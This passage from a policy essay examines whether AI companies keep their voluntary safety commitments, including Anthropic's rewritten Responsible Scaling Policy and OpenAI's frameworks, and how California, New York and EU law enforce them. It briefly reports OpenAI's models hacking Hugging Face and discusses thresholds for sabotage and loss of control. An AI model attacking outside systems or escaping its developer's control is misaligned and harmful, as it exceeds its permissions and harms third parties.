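OpenAI did slow down, and reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. This is evidence that an unenforceable promise can have an effect. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI linked the two-week pause to its models' attack on Hugging Face, which gave it good reasons to improve its security even without a framework. The evidence about what OpenAI paused also comes mostly from OpenAI.

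In April 2025, OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the text before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework on August 18, 2026, and two weeks later it judged Astra by the 2025 thresholds. This would probably be a clear example of a broken promise if OpenAI had written "we will update", but it wrote "we expect to", so it only made a wrong prediction. In either case, the company had to deal with its first Critical model using a text it had expected to update by then.

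### Were specific promises kept more often?

The results for the White House commitments don't clearly show that companies keep specific promises more often than vague ones, though they should, since it is easier to catch a company that breaks a specific promise. For some of the promises, the table below shows how many of the sixteen companies Wang and colleagues credited with keeping them.

| Promise | How specific it is | Companies credited |
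|---|---|---|
| Join or set up a forum for sharing information | Specific | 16 |
| Report what a model can do | Fairly specific | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | Fairly specific | 15 |
| Cover all the named risks in red-teaming | Specific | 2 |
| Have a program to detect insider threats | Specific | 1 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Vague | 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | Vague | 0 |

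Companies did badly on both vague promises and on two of the specific ones. The promises they did well on required little of them or helped their business. A company that wants to sell a model, for example, will describe the model's abilities anyway. All sixteen companies met the promise about a forum by belonging to one government-run consortium, but only seven got credit for a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks. Companies could satisfy the specific wording without doing much of what the White House presumably wanted.

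The table is only a selection, because Wang and colleagues chose their questions to cover the text, not to compare specific promises with vague ones. Their scoring would also distort such a comparison. Their lenient standard raised the scores of some vague promises, while their reliance on published evidence lowered the scores of specific promises that companies might fulfill privately, such as insider threat programs. A proper test would classify promises by how specific they are before anyone looked at the results, compare what companies did before and after signing, and include evidence from inside the companies.

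Lists of broken promises can't settle the question either. Nearly all the promises on such a list will be specific, because nobody can prove that a company failed to "work toward" something. The failure of the companies that missed the Seoul deadline is obvious only because the promise included a date. Companies may have neglected their vaguer promises at least as often.

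## Anthropic's 2026 split between commitments, goals and recommendations

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a safety framework, and for more than two years it worded the central parts of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as requirements on itself. On February 24, 2026, it rewrote the policy. The new version dropped the company's best-known promise and put its obligations, its goals and its advice to the industry under separate labels, much as the ABA had done for lawyers in 1969.

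### The policy from 2023 to 2025

The early versions of the policy paired capability thresholds with safeguards, which Anthropic grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For example, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon needed the ASL-3 safeguards. If a model was about to cross a threshold and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause until they were. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

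The promise had an escape clause, which many readers seem to have overlooked because it was in a footnote. The clause at first covered only emergencies, but Anthropic later widened it to cover ordinary competition. Williams and Freund trace the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organization GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

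Some of the early requirements were specific enough for Anthropic to tell when it had broken them, which would have been harder with a promise to test "regularly". After the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had missed a three-month deadline for one round of tests by three days, had omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities from its tests, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the safety margin that the policy described. It judged that none of these lapses had made its models noticeably less safe.

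Anthropic responded partly by loosening the text. It extended the interval between tests to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. The three-day delay was a poor reason to double the interval, though Anthropic also argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing.

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were approaching a more important threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have required the company to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy replaced this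 threshold with a much higher one.

### What each tier contains

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in its first five months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps the structure of the February version and contains six kinds of statement.

| Part | How Anthropic describes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company plans | What it expects to achieve whatever other companies do | Keep safeguards at least as robust as ASL-3 |
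| Industry-wide recommendations | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Developers should show that thieves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen models |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | "not hard commitments but rather public goals" | Keep centralized records of critical AI development by January 1, 2027 |
| Risk Reports | A requirement | Publish one every three to six months |
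| Governance measures | "We commit to" them | Commission an outside review of compliance about once a year |
| Competitor-contingent commitments | Promises for particular competitive situations | Delay development if Anthropic has a clear lead and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained |

A table sets the company's plans beside the recommendations for each of four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for models that help novices and the other for models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough access and ability to commit serious sabotage. The fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research, especially research on AI itself. Williams and Freund note that the rewrite dropped nuclear and radiological weapons without explanation.

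Anthropic mostly recommends that developers give a "strong argument" that their models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It would like outside bodies to decide which arguments are good enough, but until such bodies exist, each company judges its own.

In the Roadmap, Anthropic sets dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and reports whether it met them. It hopes public deadlines will make its departments cooperate on work that competes with commercial priorities. It can change the goals, but it promises to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal when the only reason is that it can't meet it.

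A Risk Report describes the dangers of Anthropic's models, including some that the company uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve each report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

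The governance measures are the part of the policy most like the bar's Disciplinary Rules. Anthropic will protect staff from retaliation for reporting breaches, and will share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. A reviewer can check whether it has done both. But the annual outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could find that Anthropic published a report late, though not that it released a model recklessly.

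The competitor-contingent commitments cover three situations:

- If Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and will delay its own work until it does.
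- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The list leaves out the case in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in his long critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls this the most likely scenario and assumes that Anthropic would go ahead. The policy allows Anthropic to pause in this case but doesn't require it to.

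Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite also reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. In Fuller's terms, Anthropic used to accept a duty with a fail-safe, and now it waits for its rivals' assurances before accepting one. The exception is the ASL-3 protections, which it still promises unconditionally.

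### Protecting model weights from states

If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of Anthropic's most capable model, it could run the model without any of the company's safeguards. The research organization RAND has a scale of security levels for protecting weights, and Level 4 is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. Under its old policy, Anthropic made a firm commitment to security of this kind for more advanced models, as part of a standard it called ASL-4, but it never clearly defined that standard.

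The new policy mentions Level 4 only in its recommendations. Anthropic writes that adequate protection at the thresholds for new weapons and automated research "would likely mean security roughly in line with" Level 4. Its own plan for new weapons is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. Since May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard has not covered attacks by sophisticated insiders or by insiders working for a state.

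At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic plans to complete "moonshot" projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers. These projects could show how to protect the model weights, but Anthropic could complete them without actually protecting the weights.

One of the projects was a small prototype of an extremely secure research environment. Anthropic moved the deadline for its first phase from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on more general security improvements. In October, it reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" but had not focused on the goal's physical security controls. It had already become skeptical in May that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. The more general improvements have a target date of July 2027.

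If Anthropic had failed to meet its old standard in time, it would have had to pause or use the escape clause. Now it can fall short of the recommendation, acknowledge this in a Risk Report and continue. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, the policy's lead author, has stressed how much effort even ASL-3 took and argued that standards as high as Level 5 aren't currently possible. That is a good reason not to promise Level 5, but the rewrite changed Level 4 from a commitment to a recommendation.

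### Where the tiers blur

The bar's 1969 code labeled its two tiers clearly, but many of its provisions were worded as if they belonged to the other tier. Anthropic's policy has the same problem to some extent.

Anthropic defines its company plans as those it "expect[s] to achieve", so it can miss one without breaking a promise. This hedge is sensible in places. On weapons made by novices, Anthropic "will" maintain its safeguards but only "expect[s]" that they will keep attackers from causing a catastrophe, since it controls the safeguards but not the attackers. But its plan for automated research ends with "We broadly expect to lead the industry" in reducing risk, which is an aspiration and doesn't seem to belong among the plans.

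In other passages, Anthropic presents goals as obligations. According to a footnote, the column of company plans "summarizes commitments drawn from other sections of this policy and associated artifacts". But the plans on automated research come mainly from the Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic says elsewhere are not hard commitments. One of these goals is an "eyes on everything" system that records critical AI development and uses AI to search the records for threats. The policy says Anthropic "will" achieve it, while the Roadmap says Anthropic is "moving toward" it and expects to have achieved "most" of its goals by the time AI can automate research.

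Readers disagree about which parts of this are commitments. Williams and Freund list the plans for automated research among Anthropic's unilateral commitments, though they describe this as a commitment to "pursue" the goals. Mowshowitz thinks that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment", because Anthropic can change all of it.

The difference began to matter on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases this claim on what Anthropic expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models. The "eyes on everything" system has a target date of January 1, 2027. The policy sets no deadline, so the plans could describe what must be in place when the threshold is met, in which case Anthropic may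 already be late, or what it will do afterwards, in which case it isn't.

Anthropic can also drop a goal while keeping a related plan. In October, it retired a Roadmap goal about Claude's Constitution, the document that describes the values it wants its models to have. Under that goal, it had checked samples of training data against the Constitution, which it no longer does routinely. But its policy still includes a plan to use AI to look for training data that conflicts with the Constitution, at a threshold Anthropic has now met. Anthropic said the checks had found nothing its other reviews were missing, so it may be able to carry out the plan in another way.

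Changes to the threshold create a further problem. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the test was whether "a model" could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic can now also declare the threshold met when it observes or expects a doubling of progress across its models, plausibly because of automation. But it still defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses this threshold. That definition determines when some of its competitor-contingent commitments apply and when it must get an outside review of a Risk Report.

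The day before the November filing, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. It can therefore hold that it has met the threshold but has no highly capable model, and so would not yet have to provide an outside review. The commitment for a company in the lead also covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so that commitment might apply sooner.

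### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic justifies the rewrite by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

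The best textual evidence in Anthropic's defense is the escape clause, which since 2024 had made the safeguards depend partly on competitors. The company had also reserved the right from the beginning to revise the policy. By its own assessment, it had not crossed the next threshold when it dropped the rule requiring safeguards there.

Mowshowitz replies that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". He thinks the point of the old levels, for outsiders, was to force Anthropic to keep its word when that became difficult, or else admit that it had not. He also objects that no check remains before release. This is slightly overstated, because the Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant decisions, but the policy no longer sets a general safety standard that every model must meet.

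Anthropic's own descriptions of the old policy are the critics' best evidence. In the new policy, Anthropic writes that the old one committed it to making its own models safe enough "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Its changelog still describes the 2024 version as maintaining a "commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Neither description mentions the escape clause, so outsiders can hardly be blamed for overlooking it in a footnote. Karnofsky largely concedes this in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He also argues that rigid requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

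The escape clause also weakens the argument for the rewrite. It already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors moved ahead without them, so Anthropic didn't need to remove the promise for that reason. Williams and Freund answer that using the clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk, even if it wasn't. The old thresholds also gave it a reason to deny that a model had crossed one, since admitting it could mean a costly pause. The new policy reduces this incentive more than the incentive to understate risk, because Anthropic can still justify a release by comparing itself with competitors, although it has to publish the argument and get the board's approval.

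Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They worry that without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They value the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, although Anthropic largely grades its own work. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

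The dispute is partly about what counts as breaking a promise. As far as anyone has shown, Anthropic did not breach the old text. It withdrew its promise to stop before keeping it would have been hard, and such a promise is worth very little if the company can do that. Mowshowitz's view that an easily amended promise is no commitment applies to the old policy too, so the people who relied on that policy were trusting something weaker than they thought. Anthropic bears much of the responsibility because it had encouraged that trust, even though its footnote was accurate.

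Mowshowitz accepts in principle that a policy can combine commitments with aspirational goals, but thinks this works only if some of the commitments are firm. The rewritten policy has some fairly firm procedural commitments, such as publishing Risk Reports on schedule, but contains much less about when Anthropic must stop.

### The record since February 2026

The public record of the Roadmap is detailed and includes *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of the original wording. The table covers the goals that were due or completed by October 19, 2026.

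| Goal | Target date | Result, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three moonshot security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two started by April 2 |
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Completed March 29 |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | July 1, 2026 | Declared complete on July 8 |
| Finish the first phase of the secure research environment | May 15, moved to September 30, 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
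| Build a prototype that checks which model weights produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Achieved |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired on October 19 |
| Outperform outsiders at finding jailbreaks | January 1, 2027 | Completed in October 2026 |

Anthropic did best on the jailbreak goal. It compared its automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions, across three generations of safeguards. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took a day or two, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. The comparison used safeguards against biological weapons, though the goal also mentioned chemical weapons.

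The goal on the Constitution is better described as partly missed than as "retired". It was more than two weeks overdue. Anthropic had also said it would "thoroughly" test its arguments that its models are aligned, and it admits it did so less extensively than it intended. It did not have to volunteer this, and the admission makes the rest of its record more believable.

Some of the goals are easy to check but almost impossible to fail, because Anthropic could meet them by writing a few paragraphs. After the data retention report, Anthropic promised to set a new goal or announce that it wasn't setting one, and it announced that it wasn't. By January 15, 2027, it will publish a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to.

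Anthropic has published its Risk Reports on schedule, the first in February and the second on August 14. The August report covered the period up to July 15, thirty days earlier, which is the longest gap the policy allows. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report was less reassuring than the February one and disclosed that the bioweapon filters had been off for contractors for eleven months.

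Those filters are part of the ASL-3 protections, the clearest minimum in the policy. It is unclear whether Anthropic breached this minimum, because the protections allow exemptions for trusted users and the contractors may have qualified. The lapse must have begun before the February rewrite, so the older, stricter-sounding policy didn't prevent it. The public learned about the lapse from a Risk Report, which is good evidence that these reports can include facts that embarrass the company.

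The policy requires Anthropic to get a full external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted. For other reports, Anthropic promises only to "work toward" such a review. Although the policy did not strictly require it, METR has reviewed the sections on automated research in both reports. It had reviewed two earlier reports on sabotage.

Anthropic argued in February that the risk from automated research was very low. METR concluded in the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. METR also expected Anthropic to revise its public report in the ways the updated review anticipated.

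METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the August report that catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR used figures in the private report to calculate that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling the threshold requires. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it.

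The public can check little of this. METR discloses in a related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, because it said the information could help other developers move faster. The review of the August report also appeared almost twelve weeks after the report, so it could have little influence on decisions made in the meantime.

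Anthropic had narrowed the threshold on July 8, a week before the end of the period covered by the August report. Under the new wording, steady or slowing AI progress would not meet the threshold, even if it were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic published the change and explained that it wanted to detect runaway acceleration, but a company that redefines a threshold as it approaches it invites suspicion.

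Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold, although it could have waited for clearer data from its current models. This is evidence against the worst suspicion. Williams and Freund's point about incentives may help explain the declaration. Under the new policy, meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop anything, so Anthropic had less reason to deny that it had.

On November 30, Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it had also delayed training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei presented the company's measures as voluntary.

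Anthropic paused without a binding promise to do so, but this doesn't show that the old promise was useless, since a company may stop for other reasons. Anthropic had just met its own threshold and was under heavy public pressure. In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a statement criticizing Anthropic's risk-taking. Their organization led the statement, which more than 1,000 people have signed. It appeared the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

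*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors didn't expect the pause to be as costly as Anthropic's argument about competition might imply. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can end it at any time without breaking any promise in its policy.

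## How law makes a voluntary safety promise enforceable

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, but the company has written a separate framework that California law requires it to follow. A law can make a company's safety promises enforceable by ordering the company to do what it has published, or by punishing it for misleading people about what it does. The table compares the main laws of both kinds.

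| Law | Who is covered | What becomes enforceable | Who enforces it, and the penalty | A vague goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Large developers of frontier models | The company's own framework | The state Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | No special rule |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, with the same revenue threshold | The company's own framework | The state; up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Regulators may clarify |
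| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The Act, with a code of practice as one way to comply | The European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not enough to meet a duty |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | Most businesses | Claims that matter to consumers | The FTC; usually an order first, then fines for violating it | Usually puffery |
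| California's Unfair Competition Law | Businesses in general | Claims likely to deceive the public | Mainly public prosecutors; up to $2,500 per violation, plus court orders | Usually puffery |
| Federal securities law | Companies that sell securities | Statements that matter to investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission and investors; fines or damages | Usually puffery |

Puffery, in American law, is a statement too vague or aspirational for a reasonable person to rely on.

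### California's Senate Bill 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

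The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. The law sets no level of safety for any of them. A company could arguably meet the requirement on outside assessment by writing that it doesn't use outside assessors. The company therefore decides almost everything the framework says, and the state holds the company to it.

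Suppose a company puts the invented testing sentence in its framework, then releases a model and publishes the results a month late. The Attorney General would need only two dates to show a breach. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and the company's reasons could reduce it. But the law has no exception for a company that tried its best to follow its framework.

The law is harder to apply to the sentence about leading the industry, because it has no separate rule for goals. A court could decide that a company complies with a goal simply by having it. It could also ask whether the company made any real effort, and a company with no staff or budget for the goal might fail that test. Or it could follow Iowa's example in Behnke's case and enforce the goal as a duty, though this seems unlikely for such a vague sentence.

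The legislature labeled its own aspirations more carefully. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed the industry's best practices when they disclose information, or to report incidents involving less powerful models.

A company can also change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No one has to approve the change or find the justification convincing, and the company could weaken a safeguard weeks before explaining why. This is still stronger than the similar promise companies made in Seoul, because a company that never explains itself can now be fined.

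Another provision prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, or whether a large developer has followed its framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly but wrongly believed it was following its framework could avoid a penalty for saying so but still be penalized for the breach.

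Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so a customer or watchdog group that spots a breach can only complain. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. But the law doesn't define how to count violations, so a company that breaks the same promise with every release could face several penalties.

The state needs information to find a breach. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report summarizing the risk assessments its framework requires, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the full version for five years. Employees who manage the risk of serious incidents may take evidence of a violation to the Attorney General, and their employer must not retaliate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the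 Carnegie Endowment on implementing the law, describes the general approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government the power to verify their claims. Verification is fairly limited so far, partly because legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill.

The law also has a gap in its incident reporting rules. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers this gap a mistake.

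### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require large developers to publish a framework and follow it from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the act close to California's law.

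Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that repeatedly ignores its safety framework could still pay more per violation than it would in California.

New York has given its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, which may be the more important difference. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that a new office within the department will use this power. Its rules could clarify how specific a framework has to be, or what it means to adhere to a goal. In California, such questions will mostly go unanswered until there is a lawsuit. Illinois has passed a similar law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*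 (2026) compares with the other two.

### The European code of practice

The European Union starts from duties that legislators wrote. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

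These duties are very general, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter commits a company to writing a framework, implementing it and giving the Commission access to it. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't must still comply and show it some other way.

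The code requires more substance than California's law does. Signatories must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. They must define measurable risk tiers and may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They still decide what is acceptable, so the code shares the weakest point of the Seoul commitments. But the Commission can challenge that decision because it enforces the Act's duty to reduce risk, not only the company's own framework. A company whose framework contained only goals would not satisfy that duty, even if it pursued every goal sincerely.

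The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for another year. In the meantime, it promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That grace period ended on August 2, 2026, though providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. Before fining a company, it must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The Commission's competition cases follow a similar procedure and often take years.

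The Commission must take into account a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Signing may therefore help a company that mostly kept its commitments. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a framework based mainly on the code might look like, though METR cautions that the draft may not fully comply.

### Two complaints about OpenAI

Within six weeks of California's law taking effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, without the misalignment protections listed in its *Preparedness Framework*.

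Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. The company said the protections were required only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But it also called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

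In April 2025, before anyone had a stake in this dispute, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* mentioned in passing that cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. This reading includes no condition about autonomy, which favors the Midas Project's interpretation, but one blogger's remark would not decide a case.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to establish whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment, and admitted that it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

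OpenAI could also defend itself by arguing that a safeguard adopted as a precaution creates no legal duty. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the report that describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold and was treating it as High anyway. The argument would be awkward, since the framework lets OpenAI decide which models are High, and OpenAI had decided to treat this one as High.

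A court would probably have to choose between two principles. In contract cases, judges often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. But when a law imposes penalties, they tend to want the law to give fair notice of what it prohibits. Here the company wrote the text itself, so its plea of ambiguity is much weaker than Behnke's plea of vagueness.

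No court has had to choose yet. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and the office has announced no penalty over the model. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta said only that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

The Midas Project made a simpler allegation that same month. OpenAI had by then published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which it promises to assess each new model for the same four risks as the European code and assign it a tier from one to three for each risk. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and that none of their system cards gave any tiers, which the Midas Project counted as at least three violations.

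OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, pointing to its system cards and to the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. It had assessed all these models under that framework and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. But the framework has no category for loss of control, so those assessments can't fully replace the missing ones.

This looks like a much stronger case than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its framework. If it assigned them privately, it seems to have broken the rule that a large developer must summarize its framework's risk assessments when it releases a model. OpenAI's best reply may be that harmful manipulation, which the European code covers, is not by itself a catastrophic risk under California's law. That reply wouldn't work for loss of control, which California's law names.

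The omission may also be less serious than a missing safeguard, which would affect the size of any penalty. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, stresses how little the law requires, since companies may choose any rules they like but must then follow them.

### A separate document for regulators

Both complaints depend on which document counts as the company's framework. In February, the Midas Project could treat the *Preparedness Framework* as binding. By September, OpenAI had a separate document for regulators, and the Midas Project based its new complaint on that.

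Anthropic had already separated the two in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's law and other legal requirements. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. This separation makes sense because the policy contains recommendations to the whole industry, and a company would be foolish to legally bind itself to advice it says it can't follow alone.

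The arrangement also gives Anthropic more freedom. When it dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, it changed its voluntary policy, not the framework it had written to comply with the law. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic's argument that the law keeps companies from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments. But the law does less to protect a commitment that a company keeps in another document.

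However, a court might not accept the separation. California's law defines a framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's voluntary policy and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* both fit that description fairly well. The Attorney General could argue that a company must follow every such document it publishes. The companies could answer that the law refers to "a" framework, and that they have clearly said which one. OpenAI's case is weaker because it is harder to enforce only one document the more one depends on the other, and OpenAI told Forlini that its regulatory document explains how the practices in the *Preparedness Framework* line up with legal requirements.

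The dispute would matter for OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model, because that promise appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*. If that document is voluntary, breaking the promise would probably not violate the duty to comply. The ban on misleading statements would still apply, because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, wherever the statement appears.

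States disciplined lawyers under the 1908 Canons, which nobody had rewritten for that purpose. AI companies, by contrast, knew that a law was coming and could write a separate text for it. In that respect, they are closer to Texas, which has disciplinary rules for lawyers and a separate creed.

AI companies also have more control over the enforceable text than lawyers did. Once a state adopted the ABA's code, the ABA could no longer change the law in that state by amending its own version. California's law adopts whatever a company has written, so when the company changes its framework, its legal duties change too. However, the company gives up the final say on what the framework means.

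### Misleading the public

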